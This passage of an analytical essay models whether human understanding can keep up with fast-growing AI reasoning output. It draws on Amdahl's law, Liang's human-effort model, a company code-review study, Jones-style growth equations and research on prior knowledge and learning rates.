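The share may also shrink. Amdahl noted that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, although nobody could easily foresee how they would overcome the next. The share also depends on which work people choose to do. In a comment on a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the law assumes a problem of fixed size, and that the sequential part can become negligible on larger problems. Readers could likewise spend the time they save on the arguments where the tutor helps most. This would raise their average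 m, but they would be choosing arguments by how well a machine can explain them, and it may explain some of the most important ones badly.

### Liang's model of human effort

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who delegate work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps. He treats a task as a sequence of E small decisions and divides the human effort, H, into four parts:

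- **Specification** is telling the agent what the person wants. The agent can guess the answer to routine decisions but not to novel ones, so if a share ν of the decisions is novel, this costs νE.
- **Verification** is checking the result. Liang assumes that a person has to inspect at least some fixed share of it, at a cost of c_v·E.
- **Correction** is fixing errors, which build up like the steps of a random walk. If each step is off by about σ and the person tolerates a deviation of δ, she has to step in about every δ²/σ² steps. The number of interventions is then proportional to the length of the task, which gives c_c·E.
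- **Decomposition** is breaking the task into pieces that the agent can handle. Liang assigns it a cost of c_d·E without a separate derivation.

The sum is H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E. In Liang's terms, a better agent lowers the coefficient in the brackets but leaves the exponent of E at 1, so a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort.

This is the constant-multiplier model in another form. The amount of output someone can handle in a fixed number of hours is inversely proportional to the coefficient. Lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.1 lets her handle ten times as much, so m is 10. If E doubles every four months, she gains 13 months.

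Liang then simulates the model, drawing random numbers at each decision to determine whether the decision is novel, whether the agent gets it right and whether the agent catches its own mistake. He runs the simulation for four kinds of agent and task and for nine task sizes between 10 and 5,000 decisions, 50 times each. The fitted exponents lie between 0.999 and 1.004.

The program assigns a fixed average amount of effort to every decision, so these exponents are not evidence that real human effort is linear. The result for his medium case can be calculated by hand. In that case, 30 per cent of decisions are novel and each takes 1 unit of effort to specify, which gives 0.30 units per decision. Verification adds 0.05. The agent fails on 70 per cent of the novel decisions and 5 per cent of the routine ones, or 24.5 per cent overall, and each failure takes 2 units, which adds 0.49. The total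 is 0.84 units per decision, and the simulation gave 0.841.

Amdahl's law limits the multiplier in this example. With a much more capable agent and the same share of novel decisions, the cost falls to 0.36, a multiplier of 2.3. Specification accounts for 0.30 of the 0.36, so no improvement in accuracy or self-correction can raise the multiplier above 2.8. At a doubling time of four months, a perfect agent would therefore gain less than six months.

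Liang acknowledges that he assumes linearity. The assumption also directly implies a result he considers less obvious, that there is nothing between linear and constant effort, so H cannot grow like the square root of E, for example. A constant times E grows linearly unless the constant is zero.

The studies he cites don't test the exponent either. One is a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools than without. He attributes the slowdown to a high share of novel decisions, which may be right, but that explanation concerns the coefficient. A test of the exponent would have to measure the human hours spent on tasks that differ in size but have a similar share of novel decisions.

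### Ways out of linear effort

Liang names several conditions under which the linear result would fail, and he thinks the most likely is that an agent learns during the task. If the share of novel decisions fell in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far, a person would have to specify only about nine of the first 5,000 decisions, and doubling the task to 10,000 would add less than one more. If the share stayed at 30 per cent, she would have to specify 1,500 of the first 5,000 and 3,000 of the full 10,000. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned in this way. Even with such learning, total effort would stay linear unless the effort of verification, correction and decomposition fell along with that of specification.

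Hierarchy can also reduce human effort. One instruction, such as a rule that a program must store all times in a single format, can settle hundreds of smaller decisions. Liang expects this to lower effort by a constant, possibly large, factor in practice, but he concedes that the exponent relating effort to task size could fall below 1. If it fell to one half, tasks that doubled in size every four months would need human effort that doubled only every eight. That would be a growth effect, but only where output grows because tasks get larger. If companies instead run the same kind of task a thousand times, a person who has to direct each one separately still needs a thousand times the effort.

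Machine verification can remove almost all the work of checking, as Lean does for proofs. In Liang's model, the work of specification remains, because an agent can know whether an answer is right without knowing what the person wanted.

Liang also concedes that the share of novel decisions shrinks over the years as agents learn more of what people want, and he says the important question is how fast it is shrinking. If the whole coefficient halved every time output doubled, human effort would not grow at all, even though it would be proportional to E at any given moment. The linear law therefore does not determine whether people keep up over time.

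In Liang's model of teams, a group may gain much less from a tool than each of its members does. In his example, agents cut each person's effort per decision to a tenth, but everyone also has to reconcile ten times as much output with their colleagues. The shortest possible time to complete a task of 5,000 decisions falls from 100 units to 55, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Liang chose the coordination overhead, so the exact figure means little. But people who share their understanding also have to talk to each other, so an m measured on individual readers may be too high for a research field.

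But H is the effort of directing an agent, and someone can direct an agent well without understanding what it produces. An owner who asks for a profitable app and checks only the income may need almost no effort no matter how large the program becomes, and may be unable to explain any of it. H could therefore stop growing while U stays the same.

### Code review at one company

In one measured case, software output grew faster than the human capacity to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes to add to a shared program, normally after colleagues review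 it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their median length also grew, from 35 to 61 lines. AI probably caused only part of the increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of the gain was 1.46-fold, though developers chose when and how heavily to use the AI tools.

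Over the same period the company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, which corresponds to a doubling time of about eight months. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The review process changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
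| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The constant-capacity model comes close to the second row. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of pull requests, the share with a written comment would have fallen from 39 to about 19 per cent. It fell to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. In the model, the multiplier for commented reviews was about 1.1, at a company that put no limit on spending on AI tools.

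The company could also have chosen this outcome, since late in the period it began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. But waiting times suggest that reviewers were overloaded. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This figure rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Total waiting times recovered mainly because more pull requests were merged without a commented review.

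Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of how hard the code will be to maintain. Still, the result fits the view that machines can take over much of the checking before obvious problems appear.

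He and colleagues did not test what anyone knew, so their study has no direct evidence about understanding. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or comment on one line without understanding the rest. The developer who submitted the change may understand it fully, or may have accepted what the AI tool wrote. Colleagues also learn each other's code through reviews, so fewer comments could mean that less knowledge spreads through the company. He and colleagues leave open how much a person needs to understand before code goes into use.

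## Tools that change the growth rate of understanding

Someone who knows number theory reads a new proof in the field faster than a beginner does, and the systems that write the proofs may also get better at explaining them. Either effect can make the growth of understanding speed up over time. The constant-factor model excludes both, perhaps wrongly. It assumes that people who understand more do not learn any faster, and that a tool's explanations never improve, however capable the machines become.

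### One equation for both effects

A single equation can include both:

dU/dt = c·m·U^φ·A^β

The left side is how fast the stock of understanding grows. On the right, c combines the people trying to understand, their hours and how fast they learn without help, and m is the tool's multiplier. The feedback exponent φ is how strongly existing understanding speeds up further understanding. If φ is 0.3, people who understand twice as much learn 23 per cent faster. The coupling exponent β is how strongly growth in AI reasoning output, A, improves the explanations people receive. If β is 0.2, each doubling of A makes people learn 15 per cent faster. When both exponents are zero, people learn at the constant speed cm, as in the constant-factor model.

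The equation is an illustration, not an established law of learning. Nobody seems to have estimated either exponent for understanding, and the values below are invented.

Its form comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones used it to describe how researchers produce ideas. In the simplest version, the number of new ideas a year is δ·L·(stock of ideas)^φ, where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Earlier models had in effect set φ to 1, which implies that economic growth speeds up as the number of researchers rises. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradict this, and therefore let φ be smaller than 1. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, reports that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in five rich countries rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, while growth in the United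 States stayed fairly stable.

For Jones, φ is the net result of two opposing effects. Past discoveries make researchers more productive, which he calls standing on shoulders. But researchers may find the most obvious ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find. If the second effect is stronger, φ is negative. Both effects could apply to understanding. Each proof a reader masters gives her background for the next, but she may have started with the easy ones.

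### Feedback without better explanations

Suppose first that explanations do not improve, so β is 0. If U₀ is the stock of understanding at the start, its later path depends on φ:

- **φ = 0:** U = U₀ + cmt, so understanding grows linearly.
- **φ between 0 and 1:** U = [U₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)cmt]^(1/(1−φ)). Understanding eventually grows as a power of time, for example as the square of time if φ is 0.5. Its growth rate falls towards zero.
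- **φ = 1:** U = U₀e^(cmt), so understanding grows exponentially at the rate cm.
- **φ above 1:** the growth rate itself keeps rising, and U becomes infinite at a finite date. People cannot understand more than exists, so in practice this means that they catch up with A.

For example, take a community that understands 100 units and at first learns 10 more a year without help. The table compares its understanding with and without a tenfold tool:

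| φ | U after five years without the tool | U after five years with the tool | Long-run effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 600 | U is 10 times as high |
| 0.5 | 156 | 1,225 | U is 100 times as high |
| 1 | 165 | about 14,800 | U grows at 10 times the rate |
| 2 | 200 | infinite after one year | U becomes infinite after one year instead of ten |

The tool is the same in every row, so whether it has a level effect or a growth effect depends on φ, which reflects how people learn. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, derives the same result for research. If φ is 1, moving a larger share of the workforce into research permanently raises the economy's growth rate. If φ is below 1, the same move raises income but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

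A level effect can still be much larger than the multiplier. For φ below 1, the tool eventually multiplies U by m^(1/(1−φ)), because people who learn faster also accumulate background sooner. If m is 10, understanding eventually rises about 27-fold when φ is 0.3, but only about threefold when φ is −1.

The boundary at φ = 1 also matters less in practice than the formulas imply. Jones notes that the economics of φ = 0.95 and φ = 1 cannot be very different. In the example above, the community with the tool would understand 265 units after one year if φ were 0.95 and 272 if it were 1. After five years it would understand about 8,700 and 14,800 units, respectively. The tool has a level effect when φ is 0.95 and a growth effect when φ is 1, but in either case it would greatly increase what people understand within a few years.

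A tool could also change φ itself. In a 1997 model by Cozzi, which Jones mentions, some research directions help later research more than others, so steering researchers towards the more helpful ones can raise the long-run growth rate. An AI tutor might similarly steer readers towards general methods they can reuse. If this raised φ from 0.5 to 1, it would turn power-law growth into exponential growth, which no multiplier could do.

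### When explanations improve with the machines

Now let β be above 0 and φ below 1, and let A grow exponentially at the rate g. Dividing the equation by U gives the growth rate of understanding:

growth rate of U = c·m·A^β / U^(1−φ)

The numerator grows at the rate βg. For the growth rate of U to stay constant, the denominator has to grow equally fast, which requires (1−φ) times the growth rate of U to equal βg. In the long run, therefore:

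growth rate of U = βg/(1−φ)

The growth rate of understanding tends towards this value. If U grows faster than this, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth slows down, while if U grows more slowly, growth speeds up. The corresponding formula in Jones is λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and λ is below 1 if some of them duplicate each other's work.

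The multiplier m does not appear in the result, so a one-off improvement in tools still raises the level of understanding without changing its long-run growth rate. If β is zero, that growth rate is also zero. Feedback with φ below 1 can amplify exponential growth from another source but cannot produce it alone.

That growth could also come from people. MacAskill and Moorhouse's upper estimate for growth in human research effort is 4 per cent a year. If c grew at that rate and φ were 0.3, understanding would double about every 12 years even with β at zero. With the same growth in c and β still at zero, φ would have to be about 0.98 for understanding to match a four-month doubling of A.

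Understanding keeps pace with A if βg/(1−φ) is at least g, which simplifies to:

β + φ ≥ 1

If φ + β is greater than 1, U eventually catches up with A and then grows at the same rate, because there is nothing more to understand. If φ + β is exactly 1, coverage settles at (cm/g)^(1/(1−φ)), or at 100 per cent if that is larger than 1, so the multiplier m can have a lasting effect. For example, with φ at 0.3 and β at 0.7, a tool that multiplies m by 10 could raise coverage from 2 to 54 per cent.

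The condition needs qualifying when φ = 1 and β = 0. Understanding then grows exponentially at the rate cm, so people keep pace only if cm is at least g. A strong enough tool can therefore let people keep up when they would otherwise fall behind.

### A worked case

Suppose that φ is 0.3, β is 0.2 and A doubles every four months. U then grows at 0.2/0.7, or two sevenths, of the growth rate of A, so understanding doubles every 14 months. That is very fast by human standards, but coverage still halves about every 5.6 months, and the lag grows by about 0.7 months each month. If coverage began at 50 per cent, it would be about 11 per cent after a year and 3 per cent after two.

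A tenfold tool would not change these long-run rates, but it could make people look as if they were catching up. Suppose understanding has already settled at its long-run growth rate, and coverage is 40 per cent when the tool arrives:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage without the tool | 40% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Coverage with the tool | 40% | 67% | 27% | 8% |

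With the tool, coverage peaks at about 79 per cent after seven months. Understanding grows more than 13-fold in the first year, while A grows eightfold. Its growth then slows, and coverage eventually halves every 5.6 months again. Anyone who studied only the first year would probably conclude that the tool had permanently changed the growth rate. In the long run the tool shortens the lag by about 19 months, compared with 13 in the constant-factor model, because feedback amplifies its effect.

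### Repeated constant-factor gains

The distinction between a level effect and a growth effect is clear for a single tool but less clear for a series of tools. Suppose a new tool arrives each year and doubles m. Each tool only multiplies the speed of understanding by a constant, but together they make m grow exponentially. The amount people newly understand each year then doubles annually, even without feedback. If m grows at rate h, the long-run growth rate of U is (h + βg)/(1−φ).

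This lasts only as long as the improvements keep coming. Economic growth is a precedent. Jones attributes about 80 per cent of post-war growth in the United States to rising education and the rising share of resources devoted to research. In his model, each increase has a level effect. A long series of them can sustain growth for decades, but the share of people doing research cannot rise above 100 per cent.

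Amdahl's law could limit the gains from a series of improvements in explanation much sooner. If a reader has to do a fifth of the work herself, a tutor has to speed up the rest 2.7-fold to double her speed and 16-fold to quadruple it. A third doubling is impossible because she can never become more than five times as fast. The reader's speed would level off even if the tutor kept improving exponentially.

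A positive β has the same problem, though less obviously, because A^β is a series of constant-factor gains, one for each doubling of A. With β at 0.2 and a four-month doubling time, the gains add up to a factor of 1.5 after one year, four after three and a third years and 64 after ten. If a fifth of the work could not be sped up, limiting the total gain to a factor of five, β could stay at 0.2 for just under four years. It would then have to fall to zero, ending the exponential growth of understanding.

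The same reasoning applies to the coefficient on human effort in Liang's model. If it halved every eight months, a person working fixed hours could handle output that doubled every eight months, which would be a growth effect. But with the 2.8-fold limit in his medium case, the halving would last only about a year. For it to continue, the share of novel decisions would have to fall from 30 per cent to under 4 per cent after two years and under half a per cent after four, and the other parts of the effort would have to shrink with it.

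### The human-bottleneck bound

A related model of AI research allows the human share of the work to keep shrinking. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can perform and some of which only people can. He calls the most research that could then take place with unlimited computing power the human-bottleneck bound:

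R̄(α) = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can perform. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. In his model σ is between 0 and 1, so the tasks are complements, and people are a bottleneck as long as some tasks need them.

If σ is 0, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, and the bound is L/(1−α). This is Amdahl's limit, with 1−α as the part of the work that nobody can speed up. When AI can perform 80 per cent of the tasks, research can go at most five times as fast as it would with people alone. With Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61 for σ, that limit is 62 times, rising to about 370 when AI can perform 90 per cent of the tasks and more than 130,000 at 99 per cent. At every level of automation, the bound is proportional to L,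 so halving the number of researchers halves the bound.

The upper bound rises faster the more quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli estimates the speed of this takeover from METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths. In his baseline, every doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Each doubling of cumulative research input raises the bound about 11-fold, but actual research rises much less if AI labour is scarce. He also assumes that the human-only share shrinks by a constant percentage for each 1 per cent increase in the level of AI technology, and he calls this assumption particularly important.

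His estimates do not carry over to understanding. Research still gets done when a machine takes over a task, but a reader has not understood a proof if a machine reconstructs it for her, because U counts only what people can do without the machine. The idea that the ceiling on m can rise does carry over. It rises only if machines reduce the work the reader must do herself while leaving her equally able at the end.

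The required reduction is large. Suppose a reader needs two hours of her own work on a proof, whatever the tutor does, and σ is 0. To sustain a β of 0.2 while A doubles every four months, that time would have to fall below two minutes within ten years. If σ were 0.61, a fall to about 24 minutes would be enough. But a σ that high seems doubtful for a single reader, since more background material can hardly replace her own attempt to use the argument.

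Tadepalli's main question is whether AI progress could accelerate by itself with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing hardware. It does so in 49 per cent of his simulations, a share he says is not a probability. If A accelerated this way, the condition for keeping pace would become stricter. For example, if the growth rate of A rose in proportion to A^ε, β + φ would have to be at least 1 + ε.

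The opposite could also happen. In his model, when AI takes over research tasks too slowly, the remaining human tasks hold back overall progress. If understanding earlier results were one of those tasks, a widening comprehension gap would slow the growth of A, which would in turn limit the gap.

### What each case implies for the gap

The table shows the long-run outcome of each case when A grows exponentially at a constant rate and φ is at least 0:

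| Case | Coverage | Backlog | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, φ below 1 | Roughly halves each time A doubles | Grows almost exactly as A does | Grows by nearly a month each month |
| β = 0, φ = 1, cm below g | Falls at the rate g − cm | Approaches the growth rate of A | Grows by 1 − cm/g months each month |
| β above 0, β + φ below 1 | Falls at the rate g(1 − β/(1−φ)) | Approaches the growth rate of A | Grows by 1 − β/(1−φ) months each month |
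| β above 0, β + φ = 1 | Constant, at a level that depends on m | Grows at the same rate as A, or is zero if coverage is 100% | Constant, or zero if coverage is 100% |
| β + φ above 1, or β = 0, φ = 1 and cm above g | Reaches 100% | Disappears | Disappears |

The third row includes a wide range of outcomes. If φ is 0.3 and β is 0.6, understanding doubles every 4.7 months, and coverage halves every 28 months instead of every 5.6. People still fall behind, but slowly enough that one good tool could postpone the decline for years. The backlog is a poor way to tell the two cases apart, because it eventually grows at nearly the same rate as A in both.

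### Objections to the model

The equation uses one number, U, for all understanding. Tadepalli criticises the standard idea production function for treating research effort the same way, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, a thousand people who each follow the main idea of a different proof could add up to a higher U than one person who can extend a difficult proof, although only that person may be able to help with the next proof.

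Using a single U also assumes that all knowledge helps equally with new material, but knowing number theory does little to help someone understand protein chemistry. Growth economists have studied a similar problem, in which a larger population creates more kinds of products. Jones explains that if the number of products grows in proportion to the population, the number of researchers per product stays the same, and a larger population no longer speeds up progress on each one.

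Feedback also weakens if AI reasoning spreads over a growing number of unrelated topics, so it would be harder to keep up with machines that opened up new subjects than with machines that wrote the same amount about old ones. Suppose the number of topics grows as A^b, people divide their time and understanding evenly among them, and knowledge of one topic does not help with another. The long-run growth rate of U then falls from βg/(1−φ) to (β − bφ)g/(1−φ), as long as β is larger than bφ. In the worked case, with b at 0.5, understanding would double every 56 months instead of every 14. Understanding would keep pace with AI reasoning only if β + φ(1 − b) were at least 1.

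Constant exponents are another simplification. Jones chose a power function for simplicity, but understanding may not follow one. With φ at 0.3, every doubling of U speeds up learning by the same 23 per cent, whether a field is new or a century old. But a few basic concepts might make a whole field accessible at once, while later results help only with a narrow range of problems. The sum β + φ could then be above 1 for a few years and below it afterwards, and the long-run formulas would describe neither period well.

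The term A^β also ties the quality of explanations to the amount of reasoning. If a company runs twice as many copies of the same model, A may double while the quality of the explanations stays the same. A could also stay constant while people start using a better tutor. β therefore measures different things depending on why A is growing.

Finally, the equation leaves out forgetting. People retire and fields lose their experts, as Thurston saw happen in the study of foliations. Suppose a community loses a fixed share f of its understanding each year. With β at zero and φ below 1, U then levels off at (cm/f)^(1/(1−φ)) instead of growing without limit, much as capital does in Solow's model. If the mathematician who follows 36,500 pages a year with her tool forgot 10 per cent of what she understood each year, she would never understand more than 365,000 pages at once.

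Forgetting does less harm when explanations keep improving. In the worked case, losing 10 per cent a year would leave understanding about 20 per cent lower in the long run, but it would still double every 14 months. But with φ = 1 and β = 0, forgetting reduces the growth rate to cm − f. A community that learned 8 per cent a year and forgot 10 per cent would understand less each year. A tool that made it learn 1.5 times as fast would turn that 2 per cent decline into 2 per cent growth.

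## Arguments that understanding compounds

Understanding compounds if what people already understand makes it easier for them to understand more. The argument that it does, and that AI will strengthen the effect, has five premises:

1. What a person knows speeds up what she learns next.
2. What a community knows speeds up the growth of its knowledge.
3. Better tools help people build better tools.
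4. A more capable AI system gives better explanations.
5. A new way of representing a problem can change how fast the effort grows as the problem gets larger.

If knowledge helps people or communities learn, the feedback exponent φ is positive. Tools that help build better tools would make the multiplier m grow, and better explanations from more capable machines would make the coupling exponent β positive. A new representation may help far more with large problems than with small ones, so no single value of m describes its effect.

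Any one of these premises could speed up the growth of understanding without the others. But even if all five are true, their effects could be too weak for people to keep pace with exponentially growing AI reasoning. If m is constant, keeping pace requires β + φ to be at least 1.

### What a person already knows

A reader who knows number theory can recognise a familiar argument inside a new proof and treat it as a single step, so she has less to hold in mind than a beginner. Psychologists call the general claim that prior knowledge helps people learn the knowledge-is-power hypothesis. If it is right, people who start ahead should learn more than others, and the gap between them should widen. Educational researchers call this widening the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more.

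*Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined 8,776 results from 493 studies with about 126,000 participants. The average correlation between what people knew before learning and what they knew afterwards was 0.53. But the correlation between what they knew before and how much they gained was close to zero or negative, depending on how the gain is measured.

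Prior knowledge can predict final scores without predicting gains. Suppose three students score 20, 40 and 60 on a test before a course, and each gains 15 points. Their first scores predict their final scores perfectly, even though all three learned the same amount. Simonsmeier and colleagues point out that many researchers, including some of their own team in earlier work, had mistaken such stable differences between students for evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn.

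Subtracting the first score from the final one gives a biased measure of learning. If r is the correlation between the two scores, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, the correlation between the first score and the gain is

(r·s₂ − s₁) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

With equal standard deviations and r at 0.53, the correlation between first-test scores and gains is −0.48. This correlation can be negative even if prior knowledge doesn't hinder learning. For example, a student who guesses well on the first test gets a high score and will probably show a smaller gain. In the 50 studies that allowed the calculation, the average correlation was −0.26.

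Students who score near the top of a test also have fewer points left to gain, so researchers often divide each student's gain by the points that were still available. The average correlation with this normalised gain was −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the correction treats a rise from 0 to 50 per cent as equal to a rise from 80 to 90 per cent, although the first is five times as many points. Any test with a maximum score can hide compounding among the best students, and the supply of machine-written proofs has no maximum.

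Studies also vary widely around this average. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that the correlation in a new study could lie almost anywhere between −0.69 and 0.62. Knowledge can hinder learning as well as help it. Children who know whole numbers well may apply the wrong rules to fractions, and an experienced problem-solver may stick to a familiar method when a better one exists. *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* (Brod, 2021) therefore focuses on when knowledge helps.

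Some of those conditions resemble reading proofs. The correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gains was 0.22 when the teaching included written material and −0.19 when it did not. Prior knowledge also seemed to help more when the task was more demanding. This makes a positive φ more plausible for machine-written mathematics than the overall average suggests. But these comparisons were exploratory, and none of the studies of gains assigned prior knowledge at random. Nine experiments did teach some participants extra material first. Those participants finished with higher scores, but they may simply have remembered the extra material.

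### How fast students learn with practice

Tutoring software records every attempt a student makes, so it gives a more direct measure of learning speed. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed 1.3 million attempts by almost 7,000 students in 27 datasets, from primary school to college. Their model assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line with practice:

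ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bT

Here p is the chance that a student gets a step right on the first try, T is the number of times she has practised the skill before, a is her starting level and b is her learning rate. Both a and b vary between skills and between students.

The students started at very different levels but improved at similar rates. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) express this as the number of practice attempts a student needs to reach 80 per cent accuracy. A student at the 25th percentile for starting level needs about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th needs about 4. When students are ranked by learning rate instead, the numbers are about 8 and 7.

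The 25th and 75th percentiles of the students' learning rate, b, differ by 0.018, or about 20 per cent of the typical value of 0.09. Learning rates would have to vary more than this if students who knew more learned much faster, but the variation is large enough to allow for a moderate φ. A φ of 0.3 gives someone who knows twice as much a 23 per cent advantage, so the data could fit such a φ if the students who started well ahead were also the faster learners.

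Whether this learning compounds depends on the scale used to measure it. A rise of 0.1 in log-odds takes one student from 55 to 57.5 per cent accuracy and another from 75 to 76.8, so the stronger student gains less accuracy. But both students' odds of a correct answer rise by 10.5 per cent, and another attempt will raise them by 10.5 per cent again. Linear growth in log-odds is therefore exponential growth in odds but slowing growth in accuracy.

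In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the learning rates vary more than the word "astonishing" suggests, and that the measurement begins after the initial lesson. A student who learns a lot from the lesson and then needs little practice can have the same measured learning rate (b) as one who learns little from the lesson and needs a lot of practice. This is a serious problem for applying the result to AI explanations, which are more like the lesson than the practice.

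Lee and colleagues also found that the similarity in learning rates depends on which attempts the analysis includes. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent across 20 datasets, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. Learning curves usually flatten with practice, so a straight line fitted to many attempts is less steep than one fitted to the first few. Many tutoring systems also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners contribute fewer attempts. The reanalysis weakens the evidence that everyone learns at much the same rate, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether the faster students were the ones who already knew more.

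Other datasets show the original pattern. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali fitted the same model to data from over 15,000 students across six mathematics topics and again found that learning rates differed little. They work for the company that makes the tutoring software, and they caution that the model is new. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that less prepared chemistry students learned at a similar rate to better prepared ones. Both results rely on straight-line models of practice, so Lee and colleagues' concern may apply to them too.

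Students in one course have mostly met its prerequisites, which limits how much their prior knowledge can matter. Their backgrounds probably differ less than those of Thurston's analysts and topologists. Background may therefore matter much more for entering a new field than for getting through the next exercise.

Good teaching may also reduce φ. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, the systems in the original study created favourable conditions, such as immediate feedback. If a tutor supplies whatever background a reader lacks, the reader's own background matters less. AI explanations could therefore both raise m and lower φ, so that people learn faster at first but gain less from what they already know.

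### What a community already knows

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price described about three centuries of exponential growth in scientific publications, with a doubling time of some 10 to 15 years. A stock of knowledge would grow this way if every paper helped scientists write more papers. But the number of scientists was also growing exponentially, so publications would have grown exponentially even if no paper had helped anyone write another. Price expected the growth to level off, since the number of scientists cannot outgrow the population forever.

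Publications also differ in how much they add. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) tried to measure the breadth of a field separately from its volume. Milojević split the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine into short phrases, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", which she used as a proxy for concepts. She counted how many different phrases appeared in each sample of 10,000 phrases, which came from about 3,000 articles. Because every sample was the same size, a field could not score higher merely by publishing more.

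The number of articles published each year rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over the periods she studied, while the number of different concepts per sample rose only by a factor of a few. The two also rose at different times. American physics publications fell to a fifth during the Second World War without any loss of breadth, and breadth grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of publications was stagnant.

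Milojević concludes that the cognitive territory of these fields expands linearly, but her method cannot show that the total stock of knowledge does. She counts the different phrases in a sample of 10,000, so the count can never exceed 10,000 and could not grow exponentially for long. The count also measures the variety of one period's articles, so it excludes earlier concepts that authors no longer use. She acknowledges that concepts in titles are not the same as knowledge, and that the method counts synonyms as separate concepts.

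*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It treats publications as a network and measures knowledge by how much the network's structure changes the amount of information in it. This quantity grew almost linearly for both publications and patents, even though their numbers grew at very different rates. It is debatable whether network structure is a good measure of knowledge, but this method does not have the ceiling of a fixed sample.

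Linear growth in knowledge would be stronger evidence against compounding than a φ of zero. If φ were zero and the number of scientists grew exponentially, knowledge would still grow exponentially. If the number of physics papers published each year doubles every 16 years, as Milojević found, while knowledge in physics grows by the same amount every year, the average paper adds half as much as it did 16 years earlier. Feedback would then have to be negative, or most of the additional papers would have to contribute very little.

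### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have measured the same problem through research productivity, the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity is falling sharply in a range of industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

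But falling research productivity does not mean that φ is negative. In Jones's equation, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers times the stock of ideas raised to the power φ − 1. If chip density stands for the stock of ideas, the stock doubles about every two years and rises about a million-fold in 40 years. For the growth rate to stay constant with 18 times as many researchers, 1,000,000^(φ−1) has to equal 1/18, so φ is about 0.8, which is strong positive feedback. The average researcher now adds more than 50,000 times as much chip density a year as in the early 1970s, but contributes less to the percentage growth.

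The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find therefore depends on using constant exponential growth as the standard. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts the conclusion by that standard but questions why it should be the benchmark. It is a sensible benchmark for the comparison with AI reasoning, because A grows exponentially. But a community can fall short of it and still learn more each year than the year before.

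The same calculation gives a much lower φ for the whole American economy. Jones reported an eightfold increase in researchers between 1950 and 1993. If productivity grew by an assumed 1.5 per cent a year over that period, it rose 1.9-fold, and the two increases together would imply a φ of about −2.2. Because the estimate depends so much on whether one measures transistors or productivity, neither 0.8 nor −2.2 is likely to describe knowledge in general.

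Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, does not grow exponentially. In his account, it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and that amount rarely changes. New ideas would then add to the existing stock without multiplying it, except at a few turning points.

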